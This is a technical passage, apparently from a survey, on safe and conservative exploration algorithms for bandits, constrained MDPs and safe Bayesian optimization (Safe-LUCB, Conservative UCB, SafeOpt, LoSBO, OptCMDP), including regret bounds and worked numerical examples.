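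The regret rate of Safe-LUCB, an earlier algorithm for this stricter rule, depends on the position of the best action. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, consider a learner that observes only its losses (the negative of rewards). The unknown weights that determine the losses also determine the cost through a known formula, so the learner has to infer the cost from the losses. Safe-LUCB starts with a pure exploration phase, taking random actions from a small set that is guaranteed to be safe by a known bound on the size of the weights. It then plays optimistically among all the actions it can certify as safe.

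The critical quantity is the slack of the best safe action, which is how far its cost is below the limit. If the slack is a known positive number s, exploring for on the order of ln(K)/s² rounds is enough to certify that this action is safe. After that, the limit no longer slows learning, and the learner's regret grows as √K.

If the slack is zero, no finite amount of data is enough to certify that the best action is safe. After K′ rounds of exploration, the remaining uncertainty is of order 1/√K′, so the learner has to stay about that far from the best action and loses about that much in each later round. The total regret is of order K′ + K/√K′, which is smallest when K′ is of order K^(2/3), and the regret is then of order K^(2/3) too. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √K. Safe-LUCB has the same guarantee when the slack is positive but unknown.

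Zero slack is an ordinary case, because it occurs whenever some unsafe action is better than the best safe one. Amani and colleagues assume a convex set of actions, so the learner can move gradually from any action toward any other. If the best safe action had some slack, a small step toward the better unsafe action would stay within the limit and improve the result. So the faster rate, which requires positive slack, applies only when the best safe action is also the best action overall.

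Amani and colleagues left open whether the K^(2/3) rate could be improved. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) describes a modified algorithm with regret of order √K ln K for their setting. Safety therefore does not require the slower rate, which came from fixing the length of the exploration phase in advance.

### Optimism about both reward and cost

A simpler method needs no baseline, but the designer must tolerate some unsafe rounds. In *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) use a lower estimate of cost instead of an upper one. Among the single actions that could still be safe given the data, the learner picks the one with the highest upper estimate of reward. Its benchmark is the best single safe action rather than the best mixture, so in the example it should settle on A, with a reward of 0.4.

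An action that is over the limit by Γ drops out once its interval is narrower than Γ, after a number of tries of order ln(K)/Γ². An action whose reward falls short by Δ loses its appeal after about ln(K)/Δ² tries. If an action is both unsafe and unrewarding, the larger of the two gaps determines how soon the learner abandons it. Each bad action therefore costs only a logarithmic number of rounds, and both the regret and the number of unsafe plays grow logarithmically with K. (Regret here adds up, for each round, the larger of the reward shortfall and the cost excess.)

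In the example, B is over the limit by 0.4. With intervals as wide as those in the table above, the learner rules B out after about 270 plays, which gives a strong violation of 108. Over the same ten million rounds, OPB would play B about three million times and still have zero violation. If the cost falls on whoever is present in the round, as in a clinical trial, the first learner exposes far fewer people to B, even though it formally breaks the limit. But it earns 0.4 per round, while the best mixture earns 0.6.

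Chen and colleagues report a similar contrast in a simulation with four actions and 50,000 rounds, where the best policy was to play a single safe action rather than a mixture. Their method played the unsafe action about 550 times. OPB and another method that works with mixtures each played it at least 8,000 times, because they also had to rule out mixtures that included it. Those two methods were not designed to limit how often they played the unsafe action.

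Logarithmic bounds are weaker when the gaps are small. With the same intervals, it would take about 430,000 plays to rule out an action that is over the limit by 0.01. Chen and colleagues also ran simulations based on a trial of five doses of an arthritis drug, where two of the doses differed in efficacy by only 0.004. Their runs lasted about 50,000 rounds, far more than the number of patients in any trial of this type. For a trial of realistic size, the bounds provide little information about doses this similar.

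The same researchers extended the method to linear bandits in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022). They show that some small errors are unavoidable with continuous actions, because the best action usually lies at a corner where several limits meet, and the learner can't locate that corner more precisely than about 1/√K. For every algorithm, there are apparently easy problems in which the reward shortfall or the strong violation is at least of order √K. Their algorithm's strong violation grows as √K, but its reward shortfall grows only as ln²K, counting shortfalls without offsetting.

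Most of these violations are tiny. If the sum counts only the part of each excess above some fixed tolerance ε, it also grows as ln²K. Chen and colleagues argue that such small violations are acceptable in practice, since a slightly larger drop in a patient's liver-function score has nearly the same effect on health, and engineers build in wide safety factors. This argument is reasonable for a limit set with a safety margin, but it doesn't apply if harm begins abruptly at the limit.

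### Regret that depends on the quality of the baseline

More recent work combines optimistic and pessimistic cost estimates. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where losses change arbitrarily from round to round while costs keep a fixed distribution. Its algorithm, SOLB, first picks a mixture that would be safe if its optimistic cost estimates were right. It then dilutes this mixture with a known baseline, using the same rule as S-OPS, which makes every round safe with high probability. Without the dilution, the method needs no baseline but has a strong violation of order √(AK).

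The regret bound for SOLB has two parts. The first is proportional to 1/ρ and to the square root of the summed squared differences in loss between the baseline and the optimum. If the baseline is 0.2 worse than the optimum in every round, this part grows as 0.2√K/ρ, and it vanishes if the baseline is optimal. The second part depends on the total loss of the optimal policy and is small when that policy almost never incurs a loss. For simplicity, Genalti and colleagues take the baseline to be the policy with the widest margin, so that d = ρ, but they note that the results extend to other strictly safe baselines.

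This explains the role of the margin better than a bound of √K/d does. A narrow margin forces the learner to stay near the baseline for a long time, which adds much regret only if the baseline is poor. Genalti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the first part's dependence on 1/ρ and on the quality of the baseline. The second part of their upper bound also has a factor of 1/ρ, which they conjecture is unnecessary.

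Their analysis also contains a term proportional to 1/ρ⁶ that grows only logarithmically with K. This term becomes negligible in a long enough run, but for a margin of 0.2 the factor is 15,625, so it would dominate the bound over a few thousand rounds. The extra term in the bound of Zuo and Stradi is much smaller, only 10 in the three-action example, but their main term does not shrink when the baseline is nearly optimal.

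## Keeping reward close to that of a known baseline

For some operators, the only constraint is that they can't lose much income while the learner experiments. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that earns money from clicks on its website. Its manager suspects that a bandit algorithm could find a better page, but the company can't fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any time.

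In conservative exploration, the constraint is on reward. Let r₀ be the baseline's mean reward per round, and let α be the share of it that the operator is willing to lose (unrelated to the bonus factor α in OPB). After every round t, the mean rewards of the actions taken so far must add up to at least (1 − α)r₀t.

A cost limit can permanently rule out the action with the highest reward, but the conservative condition never does, because that action earns at least as much as the baseline. The condition can only slow learning, so regret here is measured against the best action overall. It also applies to a running total, whereas zero violation applies to each episode separately. A learner whose total reward is above the required minimum can therefore have some low-reward rounds, but it can't fall below the minimum and make up the difference later.

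Efroni and colleagues treat conservative exploration as a special case of a CMDP. If the cost of a round is 1 minus its reward, the cost limit is 1 − (1 − α)r₀ and the baseline margin d is αr₀. For a baseline that earns r₀ = 0.5 and a tolerance α of 10%, d = 0.05.

### Building a reserve

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, adds a safety check to UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that always plays the action with the highest optimistic reward. Each round has four steps:

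1. Compute an upper and a lower estimate of every action's mean reward. The baseline's is known, and no lower estimate falls below zero.
2. Find the action with the highest upper estimate.
3. Add up the lower estimates for all actions taken so far and for the proposed one, and subtract (1 − α)r₀t. The result is a pessimistic estimate of the reserve after this round.
4. If the reserve would be zero or more, play the proposed action. Otherwise play the baseline.

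Each baseline round adds αr₀ to the reserve. Playing an action whose reward is estimated to be at least λ changes the reserve by λ − (1 − α)r₀. With α = 0.1 and no data on the action, λ is zero, so each baseline round adds 0.1r₀ and the exploratory round uses 0.9r₀. The learner therefore needs nine baseline rounds for each exploratory one, and first explores in round 10.

The ratio falls as the lower estimate λ rises. For r₀ = 0.5 it is 9 − 20λ, which is 4 at λ = 0.25 and zero at λ = 0.45. The algorithm also revalues every earlier try at the current lower estimate. If the estimate for an action rises from 0 to 0.25 after 100 tries, the reserve grows by 25, the same amount that 500 baseline rounds would add.

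The table follows a learner that chooses between the baseline and one alternative, which has a true mean reward of 0.6. It uses the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two interval formulas, with δ = 0.05, and assumes that the observed averages equal the true mean.

| Tries of the alternative | Lower estimate | Baseline rounds needed per try | Baseline rounds needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 90 |
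| 100 | 0.02 | 8.6 | 860 |
| 400 | 0.28 | 3.5 | 1,390 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 1.4 | 1,360 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 420 |
| 2,400 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The total peaks at just under 1,500, after about 630 tries. After that, the learner has enough reserve that it never returns to the baseline. The baseline rounds add about 150 to its regret.

If the alternative's mean reward were 0.4 instead, every try would use up 0.05 of true reserve, and more data would not change that. But UCB would stop proposing the action once its upper estimate fell below 0.5. In both cases the learner needs only a limited number of baseline rounds, either because the action proves good enough not to drain the reserve or because the learner drops it.

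### The price of the condition

Up to logarithmic factors, with A alternatives and K rounds, Conservative UCB has regret of order

√(AK) + A/(αr₀).

The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the regret added by staying close to the baseline, and it grows only logarithmically with K. Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler method, BudgetFirst, which plays the baseline until the reserve covers the worst loss UCB could incur in the whole run. By their analysis, its regret is of order √(AK)/(αr₀). With four alternatives, a million rounds and αr₀ = 0.05, the two terms sum to 2,080, while the expression for BudgetFirst is 40,000.

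The constants in the theorem are large. In one of the paper's simulations, the baseline earns 0.5 per round, one alternative earns 0.6 and three earn 0.4. For 10,000 rounds with α = 0.1, the extra term in the theorem is about 5,400, even with the tighter of the paper's two interval formulas. Playing the baseline in every round would give a regret of only 1,000.

Their lower bound shows that an extra term of this form is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose every alternative is worse than the baseline by a small gap Δ. To rule out that one of them is better by Δ, the learner must try each about 1/Δ² times, losing about A/Δ in total reward. The condition allows a total loss of at most αr₀K. If Δ is about A/(αr₀K), the learner can't try every alternative often enough without exceeding that limit. In some environment it therefore fails to choose a better action in a large share of the rounds,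 and loses on the order of ΔK = A/(αr₀).

With constants included, the lower bound is the larger of A/(51αr₀) and √(AK)/7.2. For A = 4 alternatives, K = 10,000 rounds and r₀ = 0.5, the first term exceeds the second only if α is below about 0.6%. So at a tolerance of α = 10%, the loss that provably comes from the condition is smaller than the loss from learning itself.

The proof uses the condition only in the last round, so enforcing it in every round doesn't worsen the best possible worst-case rate. In the simulations, however, an algorithm that had to comply only at the end could explore earlier and did better. Not knowing r₀ changes only the constants. If rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, the extra term in Wu and colleagues' bound rises to A/(αr₀)². They leave open whether this is necessary.

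### Changing contexts

An advertiser's options differ for each visitor, so there may be no single baseline action. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues let the available actions and the baseline's choice vary from round to round.

CLUCB, an algorithm for linear bandits, keeps a set of feature weights that are consistent with the data. It finds the action that looks best under the most favorable weights in the set, and plays it only if the condition would hold under the least favorable ones. Otherwise it plays the baseline. The bound on the number of baseline rounds does not grow with time. The analysis assumes that the baseline earns at least some positive amount in every round and that a limit on the size of the weights is known. CLUCB also needs to know the baseline's mean rewards, but a second version estimates them and has regret of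 the same rate.

With four features, αr₀ = 0.05, δ = 0.001 and every scale constant set to 1, the proof guarantees only that the learner plays the baseline in at most about 470 million rounds. But in a simulation with four features and 100 actions, CLUCB's average regret was approaching that of the ordinary algorithm within 40,000 rounds.

### When actions change the state

When actions change the state, an action's immediate reward is no longer enough to determine whether it is safe. An exploratory stock-ordering policy may earn a high reward this month but leave the warehouse full of unwanted goods. Returning to the baseline policy does not rebuild the reserve at once, because the baseline then starts from a state it would not have reached on its own.

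Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the expected reward of the sequence of policies played so far with the expected reward of following the baseline from the start. They chose this over long-run averages, which ignore how a policy performs in its first steps. They also could not use the rewards actually received, because no algorithm can guarantee those will match the baseline's when even the optimal policy can fall behind through bad luck.

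Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm for problems without episodes, CUCRL2, computes an optimistic policy, evaluates it pessimistically, and runs the baseline instead if the reserve is too small. Its regret grows as √T over T steps, the same rate as for the ordinary algorithm. However, it may play the baseline for on the order of √T steps, while a bandit learner needs a nearly constant number. The theory also assumes that every policy eventually visits every state, whereas the ordinary algorithm only requires that some policy can get from any state to any other. The proof uses the stronger assumption to put a lower bound on what the learner's past policies earned, and Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether it is avoidable.

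Fixed-length episodes remove most of this difficulty because each episode starts afresh. The condition then has the same form as in a bandit, except that it applies to the expected reward of an episode instead of an action. The number of baseline episodes then grows only logarithmically.

In an inventory simulation, the baseline earned an average reward of 0.565 per step and the best policy earned 0.603. CUCRL2 did not violate the condition at any tolerance tested, while the ordinary algorithm violated it often in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps.

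Both algorithms estimate the transition probabilities. In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023), Garcelon and colleagues give the first regret bound for a conservative method that doesn't estimate them. The method estimates a new policy's reward by reweighting data from earlier policies.

### Turning an ordinary algorithm into a conservative one

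These analyses share a pattern, which Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, turned into a general method. Take any ordinary algorithm whose regret after n rounds is at most C√n. Let Δ₀ be the difference in reward between the best policy and the baseline. After n exploratory rounds, the algorithm has fallen behind the required reward by at most

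C√n − (Δ₀ + αr₀)n.

This rises at first and then falls, like the total in the table above. Its maximum is C²/(4(Δ₀ + αr₀)), which is the reserve the learner needs for a run of any length. Each baseline round supplies αr₀ and loses Δ₀. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is therefore

C√K + C²Δ₀ / (αr₀(αr₀ + Δ₀)).

If the learner knows Δ₀, it can play the baseline until it has this reserve and then run the ordinary algorithm without interruption. BudgetFirst takes this approach but builds a larger reserve than it needs. If Δ₀ is unknown, the learner switches between the baseline and the ordinary algorithm, as Conservative UCB does, using lower estimates that the ordinary algorithm must supply.

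In the cost version of the problem, αr₀ is the baseline margin d and αr₀ + Δ₀ is the Slater margin ρ, so the extra term is C²Δ₀/(dρ). Zuo and Stradi's bound for zero violation has a similar extra term, but in this bound the margins do not affect the main term. Because of the factor Δ₀, the extra term is small when the baseline is nearly as good as the best policy. For αr₀ = 0.05, the multiplier of C² is 13 if the baseline is 0.1 below the best policy and 3.3 if it is 0.01 below.

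The same argument turns a lower bound for ordinary learning into one for conservative learning. If every ordinary algorithm has regret of at least order C√K in some environment, then every conservative algorithm must have regret of at least the larger of the two terms above. Yang and colleagues used this to obtain the first lower bounds for conservative linear bandits and conservative reinforcement learning. Their lower bounds match the upper bounds for bandits (where C² = A), linear bandits with m features (C² = m²) and episodic tabular problems (C² = H³SA).

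For a tabular problem with 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, C² is 100,000. If the baseline earns 5 per episode, the best policy earns 6 and α = 0.1, the extra term is about 133,000, ignoring constants. It exceeds the main term for roughly the first 180,000 episodes. For a problem of this size, the extra term in the earlier bound of Garcelon and colleagues is 2,000 times larger.

### Are these methods too cautious?

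Efroni and colleagues object that conservative algorithms perform poorly in practice because they spend so long building a reserve. Matteo Pirotta, one of those colleagues, had previously worked on conservative exploration with Garcelon.

The previous month, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) had already traced much of the problem to loose estimates. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, they simulated a version of Conservative UCB that could check the condition exactly. It had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, while the real algorithm had far more, so the condition itself added little regret in that test.

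Conservative UCB subtracts a margin of error for each action separately, as if all the averages were too high at once. Garcelon and colleagues instead subtract one margin from the total reward received from exploration. With ten actions tried equally often, this margin is about a third as large. They also change the fallback, so that if the action UCB proposes fails the check, the learner plays the most promising action that passes and returns to the baseline only if no passing action looks better.

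They tested the changes on 70 random problems with ten actions and α = 0.05, and reported the problem where their method had the smallest advantage. The first change reduced regret by 43%, the second by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. In a test on real joke ratings, their method had less than half the regret of CLUCB. The worst-case rate is unchanged, as it must be for ordinary bandits, because the existing upper and lower bounds already nearly match.

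The operator can also relax the condition by checking it only at intervals. If a manager checks revenue every few days, the learner can fall behind between checks, provided that playing the baseline until the next check would make up the shortfall. Garcelon and colleagues show that the extra term disappears when the intervals are long enough.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the condition to the reward actually received and assumes that the baseline gives a constant reward. This avoids Garcelon and colleagues' objection about bad luck, because the learner can always return to a guaranteed reward. If rewards are never negative, the learner can check the condition without confidence intervals by assuming that the next reward will be zero. If the alternative in the table gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the learner needs only about 20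 baseline rounds on average, compared with nearly 1,500. Lucky rewards count toward the reserve under this rule, which suits a company that has to pay its bills from actual revenue.

Experiments in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), where the learner sees only which of two options a user prefers, suggest that conservative algorithms have moderately higher regret than unconstrained ones. One conservative algorithm had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart, and another had 2.69 times. Always playing the baseline led to 3.5 and 2.47 times the regret of these conservative algorithms, respectively. The unconstrained version of the second algorithm was below the required reward for about the first 190 rounds. All the algorithms used scale factors tuned on separate runs, so the results provide little evidence about the constants that the theorems prescribe.

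### Stricter limits on the shortfall

A 10% tolerance permits a large absolute loss over a long run. If r₀ = 0.5, the permitted loss is 50,000 after a million rounds, and a learner with a full reserve may lose much of that in one bad stretch. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* instead limits how far each episode may fall below a conservative policy that the algorithm estimates from the data so far. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to earn at least 1 − α of the baseline's reward, so the learner cannot use a reserve to make up for a bad action.

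*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) still compares running totals of reward, but replaces the percentage with an allowed shortfall that grows only logarithmically. It also describes a 2025 method that keeps the expected shortfall constant, provided that the baseline gives every action a positive probability and so already does some exploring.

In *SHPRR* (2026), the learner must find the best action without letting its total reward fall more than a fixed amount below that of a baseline it can't play. It has no safe fallback and can make up lost reward only by finding an action that beats the baseline.

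## Safe Bayesian optimization: growing a safe region from a known safe point

Safe Bayesian optimization assumes that similar settings have similar costs. The learner starts at a setting known to be safe, measures its cost, and moves outward only as far as the measurements justify. In an ordinary bandit, a learner can instead explore safely by mixing a risky action with a known safe one, but this is little use for tuning a robot's controller, because a single run with a bad setting can break the robot.

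Each round is one experiment in which the learner picks a point x, such as a controller setting or a dose, and receives a noisy measurement. Every point it tries must have a mean cost c(x) of at most τ. This is the stricter bandit rule, under which it isn't enough for a mixture of points to meet the limit on average. Unlike in a linear bandit, the cost can be any sufficiently smooth function.

### Gaussian-process models

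A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. A common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation falls with distance. The correlation is 0.88 between values half a length scale apart and 0.01 at three length scales.

After some measurements, the model gives every point an estimated cost μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The confidence band at x is μ(x) ± βσ(x), where the factor β sets the width (in OPB, β was the whole radius). Suppose σ is 1 everywhere before any measurements, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. One measurement reduces σ to 0.10 at the measured point and to 0.48 at half a length scale away, but leaves it almost at 1 three length scales away.

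The information gain γ is the most information that t measurements could give about the function. It is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/σ₀²) over all choices of t points, where K is the matrix of kernel values between those points and σ₀ is the noise level. In the example, one measurement gives 2.3. A second measurement at the same point raises the total to only 2.7, while one far away raises it to 4.6. With a smooth kernel, new measurements soon add little to what earlier ones gave, so γ grows slowly. Its role is roughly that of the number of actions in an ordinary bandit.

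### The SafeOpt algorithm

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known algorithm, SafeOpt. The task is to maximize a reward that must never fall below a floor, or equivalently, to find the point with the lowest cost without ever trying one whose cost is over τ. The learner needs a finite grid of points, at least one point known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds the slope so that moving a distance r changes the cost by at most Lr.

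Write l(x) and u(x) for the lower and upper ends of the band. SafeOpt intersects each new band with the earlier ones, so a band never widens. Each round has four steps:

1. Add a point x′ to the safe set if some point x already in the set satisfies u(x) + L|x − x′| ≤ τ.
2. List the possible expanders. These are safe points x with l(x) + L|x − x′| ≤ τ for some x′ outside the safe set, so that measuring x might certify x′.
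3. List the possible optima, which are safe points whose l(x) is no higher than the lowest u in the safe set.
4. Measure whichever point on the two lists has the widest band.

The expanders matter because points at the edge of the safe set often look unpromising. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tries the most promising certified point. On 100 random functions, the simpler method did worse on average because it sometimes ignored unpromising points at the edge and got stuck at a local optimum.

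### How far one measurement reaches

Suppose x ranges from 0 to 10, the cost limit is 0.5, and the cost has Lipschitz constant L = 0.1. The learner knows that x = 0 is safe. The true cost there is 0.3, so the baseline margin d is 0.2. If measurements at x = 0 bring the upper estimate of the cost down to 0.32, the learner can certify every point up to x = (0.5 − 0.32)/0.1 = 1.8. In general, the learner can certify points up to a distance of (d − e)/L from the safe point, where e is the amount by which the upper estimate exceeds the true cost there.

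Now suppose the true cost rises by 0.05 per unit and the learner always measures the farthest certified point, again with e = 0.02.

| Point measured | True cost | Upper estimate | Safe set extends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.320 | 1.8 |
| 1.8 | 0.390 | 0.410 | 2.7 |
| 2.7 | 0.435 | 0.455 | 3.15 |
| 3.15 | 0.458 | 0.478 | 3.375 |

Each extension is half as long as the one before. The safe set approaches 3.6 but never gets to 4, where the true cost reaches the limit.

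Suppose also that the cost peaks at 0.6 at x = 6 and then falls to 0.2 at x = 10. Every point from 7 onward is safe, and x = 10 is better than the starting point. The learner can't reach it, because no point it can certify on the near side of the peak is close enough for it to certify any point on the far side. It therefore recommends x = 0, with a cost of 0.3.

### What SafeOpt guarantees

The theorem therefore compares SafeOpt with the best point in the reachable set R. This set contains the points that a learner could eventually certify as safe, beginning from the starting set, if it could measure every cost only to within ε. In the example, with ε = 0.02, R consists of the points up to 3.6.

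The theorem assumes that the slope of c never exceeds L, that the norm of c (a measure of its size and roughness) is at most B, and that the noise is bounded and averages zero given the history. If the starting points are safe, then with probability at least 1 − δ both of these hold:

- Every point the learner tries has a cost of at most τ.
- From round t\* on, the safe point with the lowest upper estimate has a cost within ε of the lowest cost in R.

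Here t\* is the first round t at which

t/(β²γ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε²,

where C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ₀²) and N is the number of points the learner could reach with perfect measurements. The original width factor is given by β² = 2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ).

With 100 reachable points, ε = σ₀ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and an information gain of only 5, t\* is about 5 trillion. Users typically run a few dozen experiments, so the second part of the theorem is of little practical use, but the safety part applies from the first round.

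The theorem also doesn't bound the reward lost before t\*, so it is not a regret bound. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) analyses a Gaussian-process counterpart of Safe-LUCB, with the same two phases. Recent work, including *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), keeps the restriction to reachable points.

### Later versions

SafeOpt switches between expanding the safe set and looking for the optimum. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) separates the two tasks. Its algorithm, StageOpt, measures only expanders until all their confidence bands are narrower than a chosen tolerance, and then optimizes within the safe set. It models the reward and each safety measure as separate functions, so the first stage of a clinical trial could consist only of asking patients how comfortable a treatment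 is. When used to choose spinal cord stimulation for injured patients, StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better strategy.

Both algorithms may spend many experiments certifying points that nobody would want to use. GoOSE, the method in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), instead expands the safe region toward points proposed by an ordinary optimizer that ignores safety. If a proposed point is already certified, the learner tries it. If even optimistic estimates rule the point out, the learner requests another proposal. Otherwise, the learner measures safe points that could help to certify the proposed one. In the example, the learner would expand toward x = 3.6 only while the optimizer still predicted low costs in that direction.

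Actions that move the learner between states add another difficulty. A rover might drive into a crater whose floor is safe and be unable to climb out. Sui and colleagues describe research on this problem, including that of Turchetta and colleagues (2016), as restricting the learner to policies that can recover from any state they visit. To count as safe, a state must then satisfy the safety constraint, and the learner must be able to reach it through safe states and leave again.

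The grid is another limitation because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of settings. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, consider SafeOpt-type algorithms impractical for more than about three settings and propose a variant that needs no grid. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* describes another grid-free approach. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, learn a model of the dynamics instead, partly because safe Bayesian optimization usually ignores how actions change the state.

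### Methods that allow some violation

If only the final recommendation has to be safe, the learner can explore much more freely. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls this setting constrained, rather than safe, Bayesian optimization. One common method scores each point by its expected improvement multiplied by the probability that it satisfies the constraint. An intermediate approach allows the learner up to a fixed number of failures.

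Kernel bandit methods can also bound total violation. Suppose the learner tries only points whose lower cost estimate is at most τ, as in the method of Chen and colleagues. If the true cost lies within the band, it can exceed the limit by at most the band's width, 2βσ(x). The widths over K rounds add up to at most β√(CKγ), with the same C as above, so strong violation grows roughly as √K when β and γ grow slowly. This learner can cross the peak at x = 6 and find the better point at x = 10.

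Penalty and primal-dual versions multiply the constraint value by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. A primal-dual version also raises the weight after unsafe rounds and lowers it after safe ones, which usually leads to a bound on weak violation.

Fiedler and colleagues point out that a robot crash sometimes only wastes a run. In such cases, they recommend a method that tolerates some crashes, since bolder exploration can find better settings.

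### The guessed norm bound

SafeOpt is safe only if the band contains the true cost, which requires a large enough β. The main difficulty is choosing B, the upper bound on the norm of the cost function.

The norm depends on the kernel and is large for functions that change quickly relative to the length scale. With the kernel above, any function that equals 1 at one point and −1 half a length scale away has a norm of at least 4.1. If the two points are three length scales apart, the minimum is 1.4. A safety guarantee requires an upper bound on the norm, but measurements alone give only lower bounds like these, because the function could be much rougher between the measured points.

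Newer formulas for β are far tighter than the original, which gives a value of about 800 in round 20 with γ = 5 and δ = 0.01. One that Fiedler and colleagues review is

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R is the scale of the noise. With B = 10, R = 0.1 and the same γ and δ, β is 10.5, nearly all of which comes from B. So the width of the band depends mostly on a number that the user has to supply. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of characterizing the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into an upper bound. In practice most users skip the formula and set β to 2 or 3, as *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* documents.

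To find out how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 experiments per run. They measured performance as how far the function value at the recommended point was above the safety threshold, divided by how far the true optimum was above it.

| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
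|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The runs with a stated B used δ = 0.01, so at most 1% of them should have been unsafe. With B = 2.5, the average failure rate met this target, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on the worst one the failure rate was 13 times the target. Guessing high is not a good solution either, because when B was twice the true norm, the bands were so wide that two thirds of the runs never got started.

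### Replacing the norm bound

LoSBO, the remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose, uses the Gaussian process only to decide where to measure. For safety it relies on L and on a bound E on the size of the noise. After a measurement y at x, it certifies x′ if

y + E + L|x − x′| ≤ τ.

The true cost at x is at most y + E, and the slope is at most L, so x′ is certainly safe if both bounds are right. With E = 0.02 and a measurement of 0.31 at x = 0, the learner in the example can certify points up to 1.7. Users can then tune β freely, because a bad choice of β affects only how well the learner explores.

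L can be wrong too. If the learner in the example assumes a slope of at most 0.1 and the true slope is 0.2, its first step to 1.8 could take it to a cost of 0.66. Fiedler and colleagues did not test this in their experiments, because they calculated L from the true function and added 10%. They defend LoSBO by arguing that engineers can judge a slope or a noise level much better than a norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests taking L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. LoSBO also has no guarantee of finding the best reachable point. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, though they did not see this happen.

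Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm from data. They generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and use a value near the top of the range of their norms. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for only two. On a function with a norm of 5, their algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum, while SafeOpt broke the limit with B = 1 and explored too slowly with B = 25. With their settings, the theorem guarantees only about an 89% probability that the whole run is safe. It also assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. They acknowledge that this assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function, so the method still relies on a guess by the user.

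Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do not use a norm or a slope. They draw random functions from a model that the user chooses, adjust them to fit the data, and use the highest and lowest values at each point as the band. The method can handle functions with jumps, and it tuned a real pendulum controller in 20 experiments, none of which were unsafe. However, its guarantee applies to each round separately, so at the 10% failure probability they chose, it would allow two unsafe experiments in 20 on average, even if the user's model were exactly right.

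*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates an upper bound on the norm from how quickly an interpolating function converges as the measurements get denser. On one-dimensional test functions with known norms, the estimates were within 1% of the true norm, although one fell very slightly below it. The method needs noise-free measurements across the whole domain. This is feasible when an engineer is replacing a slow controller with a fast approximation, because the slow one can be evaluated anywhere on a computer. A learner that starts from one safe point can't collect these measurements without trying points that may be unsafe.

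## Planning by linear program when some violation is allowed

A learner that must be safe from its first episode needs prior knowledge, such as a baseline policy or a known safe point. It needs much less if the designer can accept some unsafe episodes. Efroni and colleagues' OptCMDP algorithm assumes only that some policy meets the limit. It works in problems with many states, where the learner must also estimate where its actions lead, and bounds both strong regret and strong violation.

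### The optimistic program

With a known model, the learner could find the best policy by solving a linear program over occupancy measures. OptCMDP solves a similar program before every episode, using estimates:

1. Average the rewards and costs observed for each state, action and step, and record how often each next state followed.
2. Put an interval around every average. The intervals define a set of plausible models, which contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ.
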